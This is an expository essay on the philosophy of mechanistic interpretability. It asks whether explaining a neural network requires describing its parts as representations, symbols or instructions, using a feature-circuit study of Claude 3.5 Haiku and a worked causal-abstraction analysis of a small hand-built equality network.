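# Does explaining a neural network's mechanism require reading its parts as symbols or instructions?

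## What does it mean to say that part of a neural network encodes something?

Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a trained neural network's behaviour by its internal parts and their causal interactions. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace the field to separate lines of work on image classifiers and language models, which gradually converged under one name. Most of the research now concerns transformers, the networks behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers usually report that some part of a network "represents", "encodes" or "computes" something. For example, they might say that a neuron encodes vertical edges or that a direction represents refusal. People use the same verbs for maps, ciphers and computer programs, but those were made for a person or a machine to read, and the inside of a trained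 network was not. Does explaining a network require such descriptions, or are they a convenience for the people explaining it? The answer depends on what the descriptions mean as well as on how networks work.

### A claim about Texas

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by their employer, Anthropic. They gave it the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it produced "Austin". A person would reach that answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. The model might have done something similar, or it might have learned the whole association from a sentence in its training data.

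To find out, the researchers trained a second "replacement" model that approximates part of the original's internal activity with 30 million simpler units called features, each active on few inputs. They gave each feature a short label based on the texts that activated it, then sorted features with related labels and similar roles into groups by hand. In the resulting diagram, a "Dallas" group raised the activity of a "Texas" group, which together with a "capital" group promoted the answer "Austin". There was also a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" that skipped "Texas". When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features in the original model, the "Texas" features weakened and the "say a capital" features were largely unaffected. When they suppressed the "Texas" group and activated a "California" group, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

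One could describe all this without the labels. A certain group of features is active on certain prompts; its activity falls when another group's activity falls; replacing it with a different group changes the output from "Austin" to "Sacramento". The word "Texas" might still appear, but only to describe the prompts. Saying that the features *represent* Texas adds that their activity is about something outside the network. It also suggests a standard of correctness, by which the same activity would have been a mistake on the prompt about Oakland. Lindsey and colleagues call their own labels "very rough interpretations", but even a perfect label would add something to the report of activity and effects, and it isn't obvious what it would add.

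### The parts of a network

A neural network is a long calculation. A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Successive layers multiply, add and otherwise transform these numbers, and the last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. The *weights* are numbers that are set by training and stay the same for every input. The *activations* are the numbers that the network computes from a particular input. People write the training procedure, which gradually adjusts the weights to improve the outputs, but they don't choose the individual weights.

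A *neuron* is a single unit in a layer. Its activation is a weighted sum of the numbers that reach it, passed through a simple nonlinear function. In a transformer the neurons sit in blocks called multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which treat each position in the text separately. *Attention heads* connect the positions: a head computes how much weight each position should give to the others, and then adds up numbers derived from them in those proportions. Both kinds of block add their results to a running total, the *residual stream*. If *a* stands for the output of a layer's attention heads and *m* for that of its MLP, the total after two layers is

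h₂ = h₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂,

where h₀ is the list of numbers with which the calculation began (and the formula leaves out some rescaling). Researchers say that the blocks "read from" and "write to" the stream. The operations behind those words are multiplication and addition.

A *direction* is a fixed set of proportions among activations. For two neurons, one direction is (0.6, 0.8). When their activations are 3 and 4, the strength along this direction is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. When the activations are 4 and −3, the strength is zero, although both neurons are active. The sum works the same way in real activation spaces, which have thousands of dimensions. An experimenter can intervene by adding a multiple of the direction to the activations.

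Researchers turned to directions because many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The usual explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network represents more features in a layer than the layer has dimensions, using directions nearly at right angles. Barez and colleagues stress that this remains a hypothesis for large language models, since neurons can respond to several unrelated things even when features don't outnumber neurons. "Component" can mean any part that a researcher picks out to explain, whether a neuron, a head, a group of weights or a direction.

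### What counts as a mechanism

The philosophical account of mechanisms that interpretability researchers most often inherit comes from biology. In *Thinking About Mechanisms*, Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) define mechanisms as entities and activities organised so that they produce regular changes from set-up conditions to an end state. Their example is the way one nerve cell acts on the next. The first cell releases molecules, which diffuse to the second cell, bind to its receptors and so change its voltage. A complete description leaves no gap between stages. Machamer and colleagues treat the level of detail at which it stops as relative to a field and its interests; molecular biologists, for example, rarely continue to the quantum level. Philosophers in this tradition use such definitions to characterise scientific practice and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's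 *Mechanisms in Science*, have generally avoided stating necessary and sufficient conditions.

This definition doesn't require the entities to represent anything. Machamer and colleagues describe the nerve cell as transmitting a signal, but the individual steps are chemical and electrical. Definitions written for neural networks disagree about whether an explanation must mention representations, so they can't settle the question. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) characterises the field as explaining behaviour "by reference to their internal representations and computations", and calls these the mechanisms. On that wording, an explanation without representations would hardly belong to the field. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) makes the working assumptions that networks encode the state of internal variables in their activations,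 that successive layers combine these variables in structured circuits, and that the circuits implement algorithms people can to some degree understand. Barez and colleagues call an analysis mechanistic if it engages with the model's internals and supports causal claims by intervention. An analysis could meet both conditions without using the word "represent".

### Information, codes, symbols and instructions

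"Encodes" covers at least four different claims, and evidence for a weak one often passes for evidence for a stronger one.

In the weakest sense, a component encodes something if it *carries information* about it, meaning that the component's state varies with that thing, so an observer of the state can guess it better than chance. Tree rings carry information about past rainfall, though the tree doesn't use them as a record. Researchers test for information with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property of the input or output from the activations. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* how little a successful probe shows. If the activations in some layer predict whether a model will refuse a request, then refusal is decodable from that layer, but this doesn't establish that the model represents refusal there or that the layer computes it.

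A *code* pairs states with things they stand for, and both the producer and the user of the states rely on that pairing. Morse code works because sender and receiver share the table. In a network, the only possible receivers are the later layers and the researcher. "These activations encode Texas" can therefore mean either that a researcher can recover Texas from them or that the later layers rely on the pairing. The swap of "Texas" for "California" bears on the second reading, because the later layers responded to the new group much as they would have to a prompt about Oakland.

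*Symbols*, in the strict sense, are reusable tokens that combine with others according to rules that depend on their form. The digit 7 appears in both 70 and 3 + 7, and the rules of written arithmetic apply to it by its shape and position, regardless of what is being counted. The needle of a fuel gauge follows a code, but it isn't a symbol in this sense because two needle positions can't be combined into a longer expression.

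An *instruction* is a stored token that a separate interpreter or processor reads and carries out. For example, a computer's processor fetches from memory a number that stands for addition, and then adds. Some early expert systems, such as the medical program MYCIN, worked from explicit rules and could display the rule they had just executed. Barez and colleagues contrast these systems with modern language models, whose calculation is highly nonlinear and provides no such rule to display. A system can behave as an algorithm prescribes without containing the algorithm. Machamer and colleagues give the case of a biologist who writes a program for the relation between the order of bases in DNA and the order of amino acids in a protein. The program represents the cell's mechanism, and when it runs on a computer it is itself a mechanism, but of a very different kind. Similarly, a researcher who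 finds an algorithm that predicts what a network does has not yet found instructions in the network. The everyday use of "encodes" does not settle whether trained networks contain symbols or instructions in these strict senses.

### Vehicle, content and the word "feature"

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that "representation" also has a loose use and a strict one. In machine learning it often means any intermediate pattern of activation. Philosophers mean an internal component whose function is to carry information about something outside the system and thereby drive appropriate behaviour. In this strict sense, which is the one that matters here, the system must use the component to stand for that thing, and the component can misrepresent it.

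A representation in the strict sense has a *vehicle*, the internal state that does the representing, and a *content*, which is what it represents. On a road map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the roads are the content. In the Dallas example, the vehicle would be the activity of the "Texas" group, and its content might be the state of Texas, the name "Texas", or some looser mix of Texan places and topics. Researchers can locate a vehicle quite precisely without establishing its content. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the distinction with image classifiers. We can ask about content, such as whether a classifier represents dogs or only fluffy-looking things, or about vehicles, such as whether it uses single neurons or directions, and in which layer. The two kinds of question may call for different methods.

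The word "feature" blurs the division. The LessWrong essay collects examples from two influential papers. In a 2020 paper on circuits, Chris Olah and colleagues write that weights connect features, which puts features inside the network, but elsewhere they describe a feature as something in the image that a neuron responds to. A 2022 paper on superposition by Nelson Elhage and colleagues mostly treats features as properties of the input, such as the colour red or a left-facing curve, but also describes them as directions in activation space.

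Even among writers who keep features inside the network, the word picks out different things. Joshi and colleagues list four uses in mechanistic interpretability:

- individual neurons;
- directions in activation space along which some property of interest varies;
- elements of a learned dictionary, that is, of a larger set of units that a sparse autoencoder (a small auxiliary network) extracts from the activations;
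- nodes in a circuit, a circuit being the part of a network's calculation that contributes to a particular behaviour.

For their own purposes, they define a feature purely geometrically, as a subspace, and leave further evidence to decide whether it means anything. Barez and colleagues include meaning in their definition. Their features are geometric structures whose activity predicts, and causally affects, the presence or expression of a concept. The features in the Dallas example are units of the replacement model, and Lindsey and colleagues admit that their notion of a feature "remains fuzzy".

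"The model has a Texas feature" can mean that the model is sensitive to a property of its inputs, that it contains a certain direction, or that a second network contains a certain unit. These claims are easy to confuse. A researcher who finds a direction and names it "the Texas feature" has identified a candidate vehicle, something that may carry a representation, but the name makes it seem that the researcher has also established the content, or what the direction represents.

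### Needed for what?

Whether a mechanistic explanation *needs* talk of representations, symbols or instructions depends on what the explanation is for.

One standard for an explanation is a true and complete causal account, in which each stage follows from the one before. Researchers with full access to a network can inspect and alter every weight and activation, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain, but published explanations are still far from complete. Barez and colleagues note that an analysis may capture one causal pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour, and Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. By this standard, an explanation needs to mention representations only if it would otherwise leave out a causal step.

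A different standard requires an account that people can find and use. Nobody can follow billions of multiplications, and Barez and colleagues describe the field's methods as largely centred on understanding that humans can reason with, whether it comes in sentences or in plots. Joshi and colleagues distinguish an explanation that describes what is really in the network from one that is merely useful for prediction, control or communication. A label such as "Texas" could be indispensable for designing the next experiment even if it described the network poorly. Some of a network's internal calculations may also have no faithful description in ordinary language, which would limit what such labels can do.

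The remaining standard concerns success, error and generalisation. Two models can give identical answers on every test input, even though one uses a procedure that also works elsewhere and the other uses a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar cases. An explanation ought to reveal the difference. Or suppose Claude 3.5 Haiku had activated a group of features labelled "Oklahoma" and answered "Oklahoma City" instead of "Austin". A causal account could trace either output equally well, but one would still want to know what went wrong and at which step. A natural reply is that the features represent Oklahoma and Dallas isn't in Oklahoma. An account that mentions only activations, the training history and the task might explain the error just as well, but that remains an open question.

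These standards can give different answers about the same description. Someone might hold that the weights and activations give a complete causal account of the model, yet think an engineer can't predict how it will answer about an untested city without knowing what its parts represent. Someone else might routinely use the labels as a research tool but deny that they explain any of the model's successes or failures. The stronger descriptions need further support, since a reason to treat a group of features as representing Texas isn't enough to treat it as a symbol, let alone an instruction.

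## How much can be explained without saying what the parts represent?

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a network small enough that we can check a description of it against everything it might do, which nobody can do for a large language model. The network has four inputs, two hidden layers of four units each and one output, and its designers chose its weights instead of training it. Working through it shows how much of a network's behaviour we can explain before saying what any of its parts represent.

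### Thirteen numbers

Call the inputs x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄. Each unit in the first hidden layer subtracts one input from another and then applies ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃).

If x₁ is larger than x₂, then h₁ is the difference between them and h₂ is zero. If x₂ is larger, it is the other way round. Either way, h₁ + h₂ is the size of the difference, |x₁ − x₂|. Call this p, and call the corresponding sum for the second pair, h₃ + h₄, q. The second hidden layer then calculates

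k₁ = ReLU(p − q), k₂ = ReLU(q − p), k₃ = p, k₄ = q,

and the output is

y = ReLU(k₁ + k₂ − 0.99k₃ − 0.99k₄).

The last two weights have to be negative. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which presents a larger version of the same network, subtracts the corresponding terms in its formula for the output. If they were +0.99, y would be positive whenever either pair was unequal, and the network couldn't distinguish one unequal pair from two.

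Three binary inputs are enough to see how it behaves.

| Input (x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | Sum before the last ReLU | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 | 0.01 |
| (1, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 1) | −0.99 − 0.99 = −1.98 | 0 |

Since k₁ + k₂ is just |p − q|, the whole network reduces to one line:

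y = ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99(p + q)).

### Three descriptions of one network

These equations describe the network, but we can also describe it as a circuit of three XNOR gates. An XNOR gate outputs 1 if its two binary inputs are equal and 0 if they differ. The first gate takes x₁ and x₂ and outputs B₁, the second takes x₃ and x₄ and outputs B₂, and the third takes B₁ and B₂ and outputs C. To match the circuit to the network, we count a network output of zero as C = 1 and any positive output as C = 0. For the input (1, 0, 0, 0), the first two gates output 0 and 1, so the third outputs 0, and the network's output is positive. For (1, 0, 0, 1), the first two gates both output 0, so the third outputs 1, and the network's output is zero.

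We can also describe what the variables represent. The psychologist David Premack introduced a task, now often called hierarchical equality, in which the subject sees two pairs of objects and decides whether both pairs show the same relation (same or different). Two different shapes followed by two different faces should get a "yes". Geiger and colleagues report that people and chimpanzees succeed at this task, while pigeons, for example, have not. If x₁ and x₂ stand for shapes, with 1 for a diamond and 0 for a square, and x₃ and x₄ stand for facial expressions, then B₂ = 1 means that the two faces have the same expression, and C = 1 means that the two pairs show the same relation.

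The circuit can also be interpreted in other ways. With binary inputs, C is 1 exactly when an even number of the inputs are 1. The inputs could be the positions of four wall switches, with a lamp that is on whenever C is 0. Flipping any one switch would then turn the lamp on or off. The gates and every number in the network would be the same under both interpretations.

### An intervention test for the gate description

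The circuit agrees with the network on all sixteen binary inputs, but so would a table of sixteen answers. To count as an account of the mechanism, the gate description has to be right about what happens inside. *Causal abstraction* makes this requirement precise. It is a relation in which a simpler causal model predicts the effects of interventions on a more detailed one. A causal model is a set of variables together with a rule for each variable that fixes its value, usually from the values of others. The network is a causal model with thirteen variables, and the circuit is one with seven. Geiger and colleagues state the central condition as

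τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

The symbols have the following meanings:

- L is the detailed or "low-level" model, here the network, and H is the simpler or "high-level" one, here the circuit.
- i is an intervention on the network, such as holding h₁ at 1, and Lᵢ is the network with that change made.
- Run calculates the values of all the variables in a model.
- τ (tau) is the alignment map, which translates the network's values into the circuit's.
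- ω (omega) translates an intervention on the network into the corresponding intervention on the circuit.

On the left, we intervene on the network, let it run and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention first and then run the circuit. The two results must agree for every intervention that has a counterpart in the circuit. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) calls τ an "abstraction map" and also defines it as a translation from a network's states to an algorithm's. One network can have many such maps.

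In this example, the map leaves the inputs as they are. B₁ is 1 when h₁ = h₂, which for actual inputs happens only when both are zero, and B₂ depends in the same way on h₃ and h₄. C is 1 when y is not positive. *Causal Abstraction* proves that any alignment of this kind breaks down into three operations, all of which appear here. We drop some variables (the second hidden layer), merge others (h₁ and h₂ become B₁), and merge values (the pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both become B₁ = 0).

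We can test the circuit with an *interchange intervention*, which replaces some internal values with the values they would have had on a different input. On the input (1, 1, 0, 0), all four units in the first hidden layer are at zero, and so is the output. If we set h₁ and h₂ to 1 and 0, their values on the input (1, 0, 0, 0), and change nothing else, the output rises to 0.01. The circuit predicts this, because the same change sets B₁ to 0 while B₂ stays at 1, so the third gate gives 0. On the input (1, 1, 0, 1), the output starts at 0.01 because only the second pair contains different values. The same intervention now has the opposite effect, lowering the output to zero. The circuit predicts this too, because B₁ and B₂ are then both 0 and the third gate gives 1.

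We don't need to try every transplant, because on binary inputs p and q can each be only 0 or 1, and everything downstream depends on them alone. The output is zero when p and q match and 0.01 when they differ, which is the XNOR rule. For the larger network, which uses arbitrary pairs of numbers for three shapes, *Causal Abstraction* comes with code that verifies the condition over 81 inputs, 6,561 single transplants and 531,441 double ones.

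The test would have given the same results whatever the inputs stood for, whether shapes, faces or wall switches. The gate description is therefore a causal hypothesis about the inside of the network that we can state and confirm without assigning content to any of its parts.

Whether the circuit matches the network depends on which interventions count. Suppose we set both h₁ and h₂ to 5 when the second pair is equal. Because the two values are equal, the map as written makes B₁ equal to 1, and the circuit predicts C = 1. But the network adds the two values, so p becomes 10 and the output is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, which counts as C = 0. No input could have produced this state, because h₁ and h₂ can't both be positive. Geiger and colleagues exclude this case by limiting this kind of abstraction to interventions constrained by what happens in the model on its inputs. To predict how the network behaves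 under less constrained interventions, an engineer would have to use the network's arithmetic instead of the circuit.

### Where the gate description breaks

The circuit takes only binary inputs, while the network's inputs can be any real numbers. It's natural to extend the gate description by letting the first two gates compare any two numbers and give 1 only if they are equal. This works in many cases. For (3, 1, 0, 0), for example, the output is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, which is positive, as it should be for one unequal pair and one equal pair. (The description in terms of even numbers extends less well here. If we generalise it to whether the inputs have an even sum, it predicts an output of zero.)

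However, the extended gate description is false. Suppose that both pairs are unequal and that p is the larger difference. The sum before the last ReLU is then

p − q − 0.99p − 0.99q = 0.01p − 1.99q,

which is positive whenever p is more than 199 times q. By symmetry, the same happens when q is more than 199 times p. Take the input (200, 0, 1, 0). Both pairs are unequal, so the gates give C = 1 and the output ought to be zero. In fact it is 2 − 1.99 = 0.01, exactly what it was for (1, 0, 0, 0), where only one pair was unequal.

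The arithmetic also shows why the designers could not have solved the problem by choosing a better weight. Had they used −1 instead of −0.99, the sum would have been |p − q| − p − q, which is never positive, so the output would always have been zero. Now let the weight be −(1 − ε) for some small positive ε. When one pair is equal, the output is ε times the other pair's difference, but when both pairs are unequal, the network goes wrong once one difference exceeds (2 − ε)/ε times the other. Every positive ε leaves such a limit. Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.001 raises it from 199 to 1,999 but makes the output for a single unequal pair ten times smaller.

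How serious this is depends on the inputs. If p and q were independent and equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, one would exceed 199 times the other in about one case in 199, so the gate description would be right about 99.5% of the time. But a description on which C is always 1 would do just as well on those inputs, since two random numbers hardly ever match exactly. *Causal Abstraction* defines a graded measure for such cases called *interchange intervention accuracy*, which is the proportion of interchange interventions on which the two models give the same result. We can learn little from a high score unless we know which inputs and interventions were used.

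We found this failure, located its boundary and explained it using only the weights, without saying what any part represents. But the weights alone don't make 0.01 a *wrong* output for (200, 0, 1, 0), since it is what these operations give. It is wrong relative to the circuit, or to the task of comparing relations. If we only wanted to know what the network does, we could equally well conclude that our gate description is mistaken.

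### Networks that learned the same task

The designers built the network in this example to fit the circuit, so it may not be representative. Trained networks are harder to match to a circuit. According to *Causal Abstraction*, the weights of a network trained on hierarchical equality give no insight into whether it implements the circuit. Geiger and colleagues also report that an earlier search found no sets of units in such a network that corresponded to the gates.

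The search succeeded once the researchers allowed a rotation of the activation space, so that the gates could correspond to directions instead of units. *Causal Abstraction* illustrates this with a network that encodes two binary inputs in a coordinate system rotated by 20 degrees. The input (1, 0) produces the hidden values (0.94, −0.34), (0, 1) produces (0.34, 0.94), and (1, 1) produces (1.28, 0.60). Neither hidden unit alone holds either input, but the strength along the direction (0.94, −0.34) always equals the first input, and the strength along (0.34, 0.94) always equals the second. Changing one unit would therefore disturb both inputs, but an experimenter could change either input separately by intervening along its direction.

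*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) applied this idea to trained equality networks. The method learns a rotation under which transplants along the new coordinates have the effects that the proposed algorithm predicts. The paper concludes that the network "truly implements a symbolic, tree-structured algorithm", with one variable for whether the first two objects are equal and another for whether the second two are, and that neither variable breaks down into information about the individual objects. The paper calls these variables representations, but its evidence is the effects of transplants, as it was for the gates in the handmade network. We could instead report this evidence by saying that a certain direction has one value when the first two inputs match and another when they don't.

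Explanations of large language models are usually less exact. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes mechanistic interpretability of these models as aiming at *approximate* causal abstraction, and argues that this can be faithful enough for genuine explanation. The equality network partly supports that argument. An approximate description can be a good explanation if we know roughly where it stops holding, as we do with the factor of 199, but we usually don't know this for a language model.

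### Computation without representation

We have been calling the circuit an algorithm and saying that the network computes it. On the account that the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini gives in *Physical Computation* (2015), this doesn't commit us to representations. For him, a system computes if it is a mechanism with the function of processing certain states, which he calls *vehicles*, according to a rule that is sensitive only to differences between parts of the vehicles. The vehicles need not represent anything. Since the rule ignores all their other physical properties, the same computation can be done with voltages, gears or water pipes. Digestion isn't computation on this account, because what happens to food in the stomach depends on its chemistry.

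An XNOR gate fits this account well. Its rule is to produce one kind of state if the two incoming states are alike and another kind if they differ. The labels 0 and 1 let us tell the states apart, but they need not stand for anything. They are also partly a matter of convention. If we had counted a positive output as 1 instead of 0, the third gate would have been an XOR gate, which gives 1 when its inputs differ. The network's arithmetic fits the account too, provided that the rule may depend on how large the differences between states are. The account also requires a function, and the handmade network has one because its designers intended it to do something. For a trained network, one would presumably have to appeal to the training objective or to how people use the network. This requirement goes beyond causal structure, but it isn't yet a claim about content.

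The philosopher Jerry Fodor summed up the opposing view as "no computation without representation". Geiger and colleagues cite Michael Rescorla as defending a more limited version, that computational explanations in many important cases in cognitive science essentially refer to representational properties. One argument for this view is that we often describe a computation as a function on things that aren't inside the machine. For example, people say that a calculator adds numbers, though it contains voltages.

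Suppose a machine joins strings of marks on a tape, so that given || and ||| it produces |||||. If a string of *n* marks stands for the number *n*, the machine has added 2 and 3. But if a string of *n* marks stands for *n* − 1, which lets a single mark represent zero, the machine has turned 1 and 2 into 4, so it doesn't add. It manipulates the marks in the same way in both cases. Whether it computes addition therefore depends on what the marks represent, and an explanation of how it adds has to include that.

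A defender of Piccinini's account can reply that the machine's mechanism explains how it computes a function from strings to strings, and that people's use of the strings for numbers is a further fact about the people. This seems right if we want to explain why the machine produced a particular string, but it is less satisfying if we want to explain why its sums are correct. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how we describe what we want to explain. The question "Why is the output 0.01 for (1, 0, 0, 0)?" mentions no content, and neither does the full answer. But "How does this child recognise that the two faces match, just as the two shapes do?" is about faces and shapes, so an answer that didn't mention them would at least need a supplement connecting it to them.

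Geiger and colleagues show how one could build the slogan into their framework by restricting which interventions count, perhaps to meaningful operations on suitable representational vehicles. Their basic definition of implementation doesn't include this restriction and is based on causal structure. They also assume that computational explanation is a kind of causal explanation, which they note Piccinini rejects. *How Computation Explains* (Richmond 2022) holds that computational explanations help cognitive scientists build clear models of the causal structures they are looking for, and that we can understand how they do so without a metaphysics of computation. On this view, we could call the equality network a circuit because the circuit makes its causal structure easy to see, and leave open whether the network really computes.

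### Are these mechanistic explanations?

Philosophers also disagree about whether interpretability research can give mechanistic explanations in the sense familiar from biology. Kästner and Crook argue in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* that it can, and that sufficiently complex AI systems are best studied as biologists study organisms, by coordinated research into how the parts work together. *Decomposition* divides a behaviour into simpler functions, *localisation* assigns each function to a part of the system, and *recomposition* puts the system back together using what researchers have learned. For the equality network, researchers would separate the comparison of the first pair from the comparison of the second, locate the first comparison in h₁ and h₂ and the second in h₃ and h₄, and then derive the output from both.

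Kästner and Crook illustrate the benefits of looking inside a network with CLIP, a model trained to predict which text accompanied an image on the internet. If someone stuck a paper label with the word "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had not revealed this problem, and highlighting the label as the influential part of the image would not have explained why it outweighed the fruit. Researchers who looked inside found neurons that responded both to pictures and to written words, which Kästner and Crook argue made the behaviour easy to explain and predict. The explanation mentions pictures and words, but only as causes of the neurons' activity. One can add that the neurons represent phones, or some other concept, but the explanation depends on a picture and a written word having the same effect on later layers.

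Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, matches networks more fully to the philosophers' definition. In an image classifier, the set-up conditions include the model's parameters, the intermediate activities are operations such as convolution and pooling, and the process ends with a probability for each class. The entities are medium-independent vehicles, much as in Piccinini's account. Rabiza admits that it may be unclear how structures in a network qualify as entities in a mechanism. He assumes for this paper that neurons are mathematical abstractions of components that ultimately belong to the physical hardware.

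Much depends on that assumption. A biologist can point to where the molecules and receptors are in a nerve cell. The thirteen variables of the equality network, however, correspond to whatever the chip is doing when it calculates them, and the same hardware might calculate h₁ and h₃ one after the other. Elber-Dorozko and Shagrir (2019), in *Integrating computation into the mechanistic hierarchy in the cognitive and neural sciences*, identify a related difficulty. Implementation is a mapping between the states of an abstract computational system and those of a physical one, whereas a mechanism is related to its components as a whole is to its parts. Showing that a circuit abstracts a network establishes a mapping, but does not by itself show that the gates are parts of the network.

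In the handmade network the two relations coincide, because each of the first two gates corresponds to its own pair of units. In the trained network they don't, because the gates correspond to directions that spread across many units, and one unit can contribute to several directions. People who think a direction can be a part will say that the trained network has a mechanism with three gates, while those who think parts must be separable pieces will say that researchers have found a useful causal summary but no mechanism in the biologist's sense.

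In a 2026 conference talk, *Does Mechanistic Interpretability Research Provide Mechanistic Explanations?*, Stein argues that the answer is no. Several philosophers have held that systems with a sufficiently complex structure resist decomposition and therefore mechanistic explanation. Neural networks appear to have such a structure. Either this appearance is misleading and networks can be decomposed, or the research does not provide genuine mechanistic explanations. Stein argues that empirical evidence counts against the first option and that case studies of central examples in the field support the second.

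The trained equality network resists decomposition into groups of neurons, but it can be decomposed into directions, and interventions on those directions have separate, predictable effects. To show that this is not a mechanistic explanation, the argument would have to give a reason why parts must be more than that. Even if Stein is right, that would change only what kind of explanation this is, and the circuit would still predict the effects of the transplants. Neither side's criterion, for parts or for their organisation, requires the parts to represent anything. Whether the equality network is a mechanism and whether its directions represent sameness are therefore separate questions, and a philosopher could answer yes to either one and no to the other.

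### Is a full list of weights already an explanation?

The arithmetic was enough to derive both the gates and the point at which they fail. One might therefore argue that a full list of a network's weights and operations already explains the network completely, without any need to describe gates or representations.

The claim is plausible for the handmade network. The list contains only 36 weights, 12 of which are zero, but we can use it to calculate the output for every input and every intervention, including the cases the circuit gets wrong. It's hard to see what else a true and complete causal account would need. The list leaves no gap between stages for the statement "h₃ and h₄ represent whether the faces differ" to fill.

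This standard is too easy to meet. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines the interpretation of a circuit using causal abstraction and notes that every circuit is an interpretation of itself, "albeit this is not very useful". The condition for causal abstraction holds automatically if τ leaves every value unchanged. By this standard, researchers already have a perfect interpretation of every trained network, but they don't regard those networks as explained.

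Geiger and colleagues open their paper with a similar thought about brains. Many philosophers and cognitive scientists have argued that even if neuroscientists could record every neuron while an animal performed a task, and could alter any of them, they would still be far from understanding how the animal thinks. Interpretability researchers already have this kind of access to neural networks, and most of their work remains to be done.

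They would be missing, among other things, information about which details matter. *Causal Abstraction* borrows an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, about a bird trained to peck at anything red. If the bird pecks at a crimson target, it is misleading to say that it pecked because the target was crimson, since it would have pecked at a scarlet one too. In the same way, the list explains why (1, 0, 0, 1) gives an output of zero by using differences of exactly 1 and 1, though differences of 3 and 2 would have given the same output. The output was zero because neither difference was more than 199 times the other. This fact isn't on the list and has to be derived from it. The derivation takes a few lines for 36 weights, but nobody knows how to do it in general for billions, and there may be no compact result to find, as Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording suggest in *What does it mean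 to understand a neural network?* (2019).

A defender of the list could answer that these limitations are ours rather than the explanation's, since a being that could survey all the consequences of the weights at once would need no gates. That may be true, but it implies that what counts as an explanation depends partly on who is asking. Under Kästner and Crook's notion of opacity, a system is opaque to somebody who lacks knowledge of the elements relevant to their own aims, so the same system can be opaque to a regulator and transparent to an engineer. A chip designer who wants to reproduce the equality network needs only the 36 weights, while someone deciding whether to rely on it needs the factor of 199.

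Even a being without our limitations could not answer some questions from the weights alone. Geiger and colleagues point out that we often want to know what a system will do after further training. That also depends on the new examples and the training procedure. But we can add those facts to the causal account, and they are no more about representation than the weights are.

The claim about the list is right about causal completeness but wrong about what people need from an explanation. Judging by the equality network, though, the missing element is abstraction. We found the gates by grouping variables and ignoring irrelevant differences, and we found their limits with a little algebra. We could do all of this while treating the inputs as mere numbers.

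However, Geiger and colleagues took the circuit from psychologists' hypotheses about how people and animals compare relations between objects. They had to propose an algorithm before they could learn a rotation, and they drew it from a description of the task in terms of objects and sameness. The test would have given the same result wherever the algorithm came from, but the researchers did not derive the algorithm from the weights.

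## What does it add to say that a part represents something?

Perhaps content helps people think of hypotheses, as it did with the equality network, and they can drop it afterwards. Those who believe it does more usually start from what we want to explain, often why a system got something right or wrong, or what it will do next.

### Right answers, wrong answers and new inputs

We usually ask why a model named the right capital, which describes the output by what it means, rather than why it produced a particular list of probabilities. Showing how the token "Austin" received the highest probability would explain the output but not the success, because it wouldn't mention that Austin is the capital of the state that contains Dallas. If an intermediate state of the model represents Texas, we can explain the success by saying that the model went from a city to its state and from the state to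 its capital, and that both steps agree with the geography. As Williams and colleagues put it, content makes sense of the causal interactions between vehicles, the parts that carry the content. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, goes further and says that complex linguistic tasks can't be explained clearly without appealing to representation.

Another argument is that a representation can be wrong, but a state that merely carries information can't. Suppose a neuron responds equally to faces and to electrical outlets that look like faces. If we consider only the information it carries, that information is about a class that includes both, so its response to an outlet isn't a mistake. *Use and usability* (2026) describes two ways to count some responses as mistakes. We can assume that faces matter more to the organism than face-like objects do, in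 which case a response to an outlet misrepresents it as a face. Or we can count only information in a usable format, such as whatever a linear decoder could extract, and treat the mistakes of the best possible decoder of that kind as misrepresentations. Both add an assumption about what the information is for or how something could use it, which a list of activations doesn't contain.

The remaining argument is that one short claim about what a part represents can cover many cases. "This group of features represents the state that the city is in" applies to Dallas, Houston, Oakland and cities that nobody has tried. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, connect understanding with compression. On their view, we understand a set of observations if we can state them more concisely, in a form that lets us reproduce them or predict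 new ones. They add that not every compression is an explanation, since a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. A claim about what features represent has the advantage of drawing on things we already know, in this case US geography.

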